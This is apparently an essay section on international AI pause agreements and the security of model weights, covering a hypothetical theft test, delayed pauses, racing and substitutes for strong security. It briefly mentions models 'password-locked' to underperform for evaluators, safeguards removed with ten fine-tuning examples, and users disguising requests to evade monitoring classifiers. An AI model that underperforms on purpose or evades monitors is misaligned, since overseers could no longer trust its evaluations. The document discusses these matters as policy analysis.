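Suppose the United States and China are eighteen months into a pause, and the date in Annex B has passed. An American company stores a one-terabyte model at two data centres that serve customers and at a backup site. The testers use an employee's login and find a flaw in the software that monitors the machines. They copy 60 gigabytes of the decoy over nine days before an alarm stops them.

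The company fails the test because the testers exceeded the 10-gigabyte limit after about a day and a half. At the same speed, a thief could have taken the whole model in 150 days, or a useful tenth of it in 15 days. The flaw is 14 months old, but the company keeps its logs for only 12 months, so nobody can say what happened in the first two months after the flaw appeared.

The company would prefer to repair the flaw and keep serving customers. The table compares this with the other possible responses.

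| Response | What it prevents | What it leaves | What China could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the flaw and stay online | Theft by the testers' route | Theft by other routes | Little before the next test |
| Restrict deployment to approved customers | Some attacks through the public service | Theft through the company's own network | That other customers have lost access |
| Move the weights offline | Theft over the network | Theft by insiders or burglars | That no data cable leaves the room |
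| Delete surplus copies | Theft from the sites that no longer hold the model | Theft of the remaining copy | That staff have destroyed particular drives |
| Delete every copy | Any later theft from declared sites | Copies that a thief or the owner has hidden | Nothing conclusive |

Restricting deployment does little in this case, because the testers came through the company's internal network and serving fewer customers does not close that route. It would help more if the company could then run the service from one site and take the other offline.

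Moving the weights offline addresses the weakness the test found, and the company can later undo the move. Staff could cut the outside links within the 24 hours the clause allows and let foreign inspectors look for remaining cables. Offline storage still needs guards, since somebody could walk out with a drive. The company also loses the model's revenue until it passes a new test, so it has a strong incentive to fix the flaw quickly. A government that relied on the model for defence might keep it running on an isolated network inside the same building.

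By the earlier estimates, deleting two of the three copies would lower the chance of at least one theft over ten years from 79–96 per cent to 41–67 per cent, provided the company first restored the remaining store to SL5. A fire or a failed drive could then destroy the only copy, so the company might reasonably keep a second one in a safe at the same site.

Deleting every copy would probably be a mistake. The company could not train a replacement until the pause ended. If a thief had used the flaw to steal the model during the two months without logs, deletion would leave the thief with the only copy. The company could no longer study the model to learn what the thief could do with it, or use it to prepare defences. China would also still suspect a hidden copy. Deletion makes more sense for a model that is dangerous even in its owner's hands, but the test showed only that the company's security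 was weak.

The best response is therefore to disconnect the weights at once, delete the copies at the two customer sites, and restore the service at one of them after a successful test. The company should also report the two months without logs. The 72-hour deadline would start only if the search of the records found something suspicious, because a flaw is not by itself evidence that anyone used it.

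The American government might refuse to enforce the disconnection, particularly if the company was important to the economy. An international body could do little about this. Wasil and colleagues explain that the IAEA can only report a violation it finds, and that any sanctions must come from the UN Security Council. Either the United States or China can veto them. Under the START treaties on nuclear arms, a joint commission settled disputes by consensus, so neither side could be outvoted. After Russia stopped inspections under New START, the United States formally accused it of non-compliance and later revoked Russian inspectors' visas, but the inspections did not resume.

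In arms control, a state can often answer a violation in kind, for instance by building the same missiles as the other side. But China would gain nothing by guarding its own weights badly because an American company had done so. It could threaten to suspend inspections or resume training, but either would risk the whole pause over one company's faulty software. It might also say nothing and exploit the flaw.

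## Should an agreement wait until the weights are secure?

The model clause sets a date for SL5 after the pause begins. The parties could instead delay the pause until the weights are secure. They could also leave security out of the agreement and let each government handle it domestically.

### Precondition, phased-in duty or separate policy

Scher and Thiergart come closest to making security a precondition. They consider it difficult to monitor every running copy of a model, and they describe one promising approach as using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre. An agreement that relied on this approach could not enforce a rule about inference until the security was in place. But most of the checks they describe concern chips and would work without that security, and they do not say that a whole agreement must wait. The strict version of the precondition, in which no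 pause begins before SL5, goes beyond their argument.

More authors come close to proposing a duty that the parties phase in. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that includes audits of information security and combines measures governments could implement immediately with a structure that can adapt to later research. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, divide a halt into a short-term pause, which relies on whatever controls exist, and a moratorium of years or decades. They cover weight security in their discussion of the short-term pause, although they think AI projects "fall far short of state-proof security". A deadline written into the treaty would go beyond both proposals.

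Nevo treats security as a national policy that needs no treaty. He proposes a two-to-three-year programme that would give the United States the option of SL5, and he considers each part worth doing even without the others. In their main plan, Scher and colleagues sketch six stages from today's situation to the safe development of superintelligence, including joint declarations, annual confidential disclosures, trials of chip monitoring and then the treaty. The disclosures would exclude weights and algorithms, but no stage includes measures by either government to protect its weights from theft.

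*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that states may prefer smaller steps that do not yet stop AI research. Securing weights could be one such step, since a government can do it without anyone else's consent.

### Why the text should mention it

Governments rarely pay to meet a requirement that nobody has written down. A government that followed the six stages would fund chip tracking, research on verification and trials of monitoring, and could then enter the treaty with its developers still at SL3. Nevo's full-scale data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and a legislature is unlikely to approve that if the need for them appears only as an assumption in an appendix. An explicit duty to secure weights would also make governments choose a test and find out, preferably before signing, how far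 their developers fall short.

The assumption matters even for rules that seem unrelated to weights. The MIRI draft bans research that would make AI more capable, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how inspectors could enforce this ban. They would have relatively few people to watch, because perhaps only tens of thousands have the necessary skills. Scher guesses informally that criminal penalties would cut total research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level.

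Small clusters are the weak point in enforcing a ban on AI research. Scher cites Barnett's finding that developers needed less than the capacity of eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. As long as AI research needs scarce experts, inspectors can watch the experts instead. Once a model can do the research alone, a violator needs only the weights and some hidden chips, so the ban depends on weight security even if the treaty doesn't mention it.

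Weight theft also raises a question of fairness. PauseAI argues that countries cannot be expected to risk their competitive advantage through a long pause unless others pause too. By the same reasoning, a country that joins a pause accepts that its lead will stop growing, but not that a rival may take it away. If the treaty contains no promise about weights, the country cannot accuse anyone of breaking the treaty when its weights are stolen. It can leave, but under the MIRI draft, leaving takes 12 months and means losing its large chip clusters. An explicit duty concerning weights would give it grounds for a formal complaint if it discovered the theft.

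These are good reasons to put security in the agreement, but none of them requires the pause to wait for it.

### What a long wait would cost

Suppose the parties wait 30 months from the end of 2026, to the middle of the period in which the SL5 Task Force hopes to make SL5 possible. Scher and colleagues expect that if better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor will fall at the same rate. Over 30 months, it would shrink by a factor of 3^2.5, or about 16. Inspectors who now need to monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s would then have to monitor individual chips to give the same assurance.

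Scher and colleagues add that hardware would keep spreading during a delay. In 2025 they thought that large secret state facilities probably did not exist, but that governments might build them as they recognised how superintelligence would affect their power.

During the wait, the existing weights would remain behind the same defences. A theft would do less lasting harm than during a pause, because the owner would soon have a better model. But waiting is still worse if the aim is to stop dangerous capabilities. With an American lead of about six and a half months, a theft at the start of a pause would give a Chinese thief about that much progress, while a 30-month wait would give both sides 30 months of progress. If the aim is only to keep the two rivals in balance, waiting looks better, since it need not change their relative positions.

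The 30-month delay could also allow developers to train the models that most need protection. These models may be able to do most AI research, and a research ban would then no longer depend on human experts.

A precondition would also let either party block the pause. A government that did not want to pause could leave its own security weak or dispute the results of its rival's tests. Since no practical number of tests can prove that security meets SL5, the two sides might never agree that a strict precondition had been met.

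A phased-in duty has a different weakness, because the parties may lose interest in security once the pause is running. Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body can change definitions and methods, but a new duty would probably need an amendment. Amendments need consensus on the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block one. Conferences every three years would review the treaty but could not impose a duty. The parties should therefore write the duty and its date into the original text.

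A leading state might still refuse to sign without some protection from the first day. The parties could then agree on a precondition that developers can meet within months, such as registering every copy of the weights and taking the few most dangerous models offline. Those models would be unavailable for a time, but this would not delay the pause for years.

### Would secure weights speed up the race?

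Better security could make the race between rivals worse. If a rival can steal the winner's model within weeks, it matters little who wins. Security makes the lead last longer, which gives both sides more reason to hurry. A rival that can no longer see the leader's models may also assume it is further behind than it is.

The reply is that a lasting lead gives the leader time to be careful. Suppose the leader could reach superintelligence in 8 months at full speed. Its rival is 12 months behind and has half the computing power, so it would need 12 months to match the leader's present model and another 16 to reach superintelligence. The leader could take almost 28 months and still arrive first, which leaves nearly 20 for safety work or negotiation. If the rival steals the present model today, it needs only 16 months, and the leader's spare time shrinks to nearly 8.

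The leader may not use the extra time that way. Barnett and Scher point out that the measures that support a halt, including export controls and secure weights, would also support an American national project to build superintelligence first. They consider such a project very dangerous but think the government is likely to pursue one.

The racing objection is therefore strongest when security comes before any limit on training, as it would under a precondition or a separate policy. Once an agreement limits training, the leader cannot use its secure lead to race ahead without breaking the agreement. The objection is a good argument for agreeing on limits first and raising security while they are in force. It is a weaker argument against improving security now, because the race is already under way despite poor security.

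### Who would be left with the strongest models?

SL5 costs so much that few companies or states could afford it, so a strict duty to meet it would leave those few in control of the strongest models. Nevo wants public money to reduce the cost of tamper-resistant hardware, which might help smaller developers. But under his plan, American security agencies would share their methods for auditing software with the leading AI companies and the largest cloud providers.

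The hardware is already concentrated. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and only 30 of those had regions with GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI. The United States and China together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world 52. Most countries cannot train a leading model, so their best chance of controlling a strong one is to download weights that others have published.

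Scher and colleagues answer a broader version of the objection, that their treaty could help authoritarian governments. They admit that central control of chips and the tracking of researchers could be abused. But they expect that without a treaty, a private company would build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. A halt would prevent this and give governments time to build better institutions.

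That is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it does not help a country that wants to use existing models, because a long halt would preserve the advantage of whoever owned the best ones when it began. Barnett and Scher suggest that an agreement could include sharing the benefits of AI. Gomes thinks subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more users where auditors can see them. However, the draft SL5 standard does not provide for public services, so until someone builds tamper-proof devices that can run a model without revealing its weights, the parties will have to choose between wide access and the highest security.

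Open release conflicts with security more directly, since publishing weights gives everyone what a thief would have to steal. Gomes would let weights circulate and put safeguards into chips, which could keep trustworthy records of what they run. This would preserve much of the benefit of openness, but it could replace weight security only if nearly every capable chip had the safeguards. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware is a problem, and reports that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Each year, models that once needed a data centre can therefore run on a wider range of ordinary hardware.

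A narrower compromise would limit open weights only for models that could help with biological or similar weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States immediately start working with China on standards for releasing the weights of such models. Chinese companies would probably give up more than American ones under any such limit, because they publish most of their best models.

### Why a rival might accept better security

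A state that is behind benefits from the leader's poor security and has little reason to help improve it. But it cannot stop the leader from improving its defences. It can only try to get something in return, such as a limit on the leader's training. It also would not want a third state or a terrorist group to steal its own weights.

The order also matters to the trailing state. If the weights must be secured before the leader pauses, the trailing state would lose the chance to steal them now and get the pause years later, if at all. If the pause comes first, the trailing state benefits from the beginning.

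It would still lose sight of the leader's models. Barnett and Scher ask whether strong security might be harmful for this reason, and leave the question open. Elsewhere in their research agenda, they list espionage among the ways the United States could obtain foreign models and measure its lead. A government that wants to steal its rival's models while keeping its own secret has to expect the rival to want the same.

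The leader could let its rival test a model without handing over the weights. However, Barnett and Scher note that a developer can "password-lock" a model so that it performs worse for anyone without the password. The rival would therefore need evidence that it was testing the leader's best model at full strength. Until the leader can provide it, some trailing states will prefer a leader with poor security, and an agreement will have to give them enough other reasons to join.

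### What could replace strong security?

Several measures could reduce the damage from a theft, or leave less to steal, while developers work towards SL5.

| Measure | How it reduces the need for security | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training earlier | Nobody has a dangerous model to steal | Existing models, and dangers that tests miss |
| Keep fewer copies | A thief has fewer places to break into | The copies that remain |
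| Delete the most dangerous models | Declared sites no longer hold them | Copies that a thief or the owner has kept |
| Monitor large-scale inference | A thief cannot safely use registered clusters | Small clusters and disguised work |
| Let chips run only approved models | Most stolen models will not run on those chips | Older chips, and stolen copies of approved models |
| Tie models to particular hardware | A leaked file is hard to use elsewhere | Thieves who have the hardware |
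| Make models that resist further training | A thief cannot easily add dangerous skills | Skills that the model already has |

Stopping earlier helps the most, because it removes the reason to steal the weights. Scher gives the example of a treaty that limits computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and sets a maximum score on tests of AI research. This would keep developers from training models that can automate that research, but it would also make coding tools worse. Nobody can yet determine the most a model can do, however, so a model might score below the maximum and still be dangerous.

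Keeping fewer copies of the weights is useful at any security level, but a company with a popular service still needs many. If it runs a model on 100,000 chips in groups of 16, it has 6,250 copies loaded at once. It can keep them in fewer buildings and reduce the number of people who can reach them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, explains that training a large model involves so many teams that many people end up with access to the weights. It describes a dedicated team that monitors how each person uses that access and looks for ways to reduce it.

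Deletion would suit a model that its own developer cannot control. But if both sides agreed to delete such models at the start of a pause, each would suspect the other of keeping a copy. A party that deleted its models could fall behind one that cheated, so neither would want to go first.

Measures built into the models themselves are far from ready. Tying a model to particular hardware might stop a criminal group, but a major state could probably obtain the hardware. Developers are also a long way from a model that a well-funded thief could not retrain. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used ten training examples to remove an OpenAI model's safeguards, at a cost of less than 20 cents.

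Monitoring inference is more practical, at least on registered chips. Scher describes programs called classifiers that would read prompts and outputs and flag banned research. AI companies already use similar classifiers to catch other misuse, so adding a category would be easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the classifiers cover every workload would be much harder, and users might disguise their requests.

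Scher also considers chips that would run only models on an approved list. He compares this to the technology meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record. Such a list would not block a stolen copy of an approved model, since the copy is identical to the original.

Both kinds of monitoring work only on chips that inspectors know about. Scher thinks inference monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered almost every relevant cluster, but clusters of 16 chips are among the hardest to find. If a model running on 16 chips can cause a catastrophe, the parties must either prevent its training or guard its weights, because they cannot count on detecting a stolen copy.
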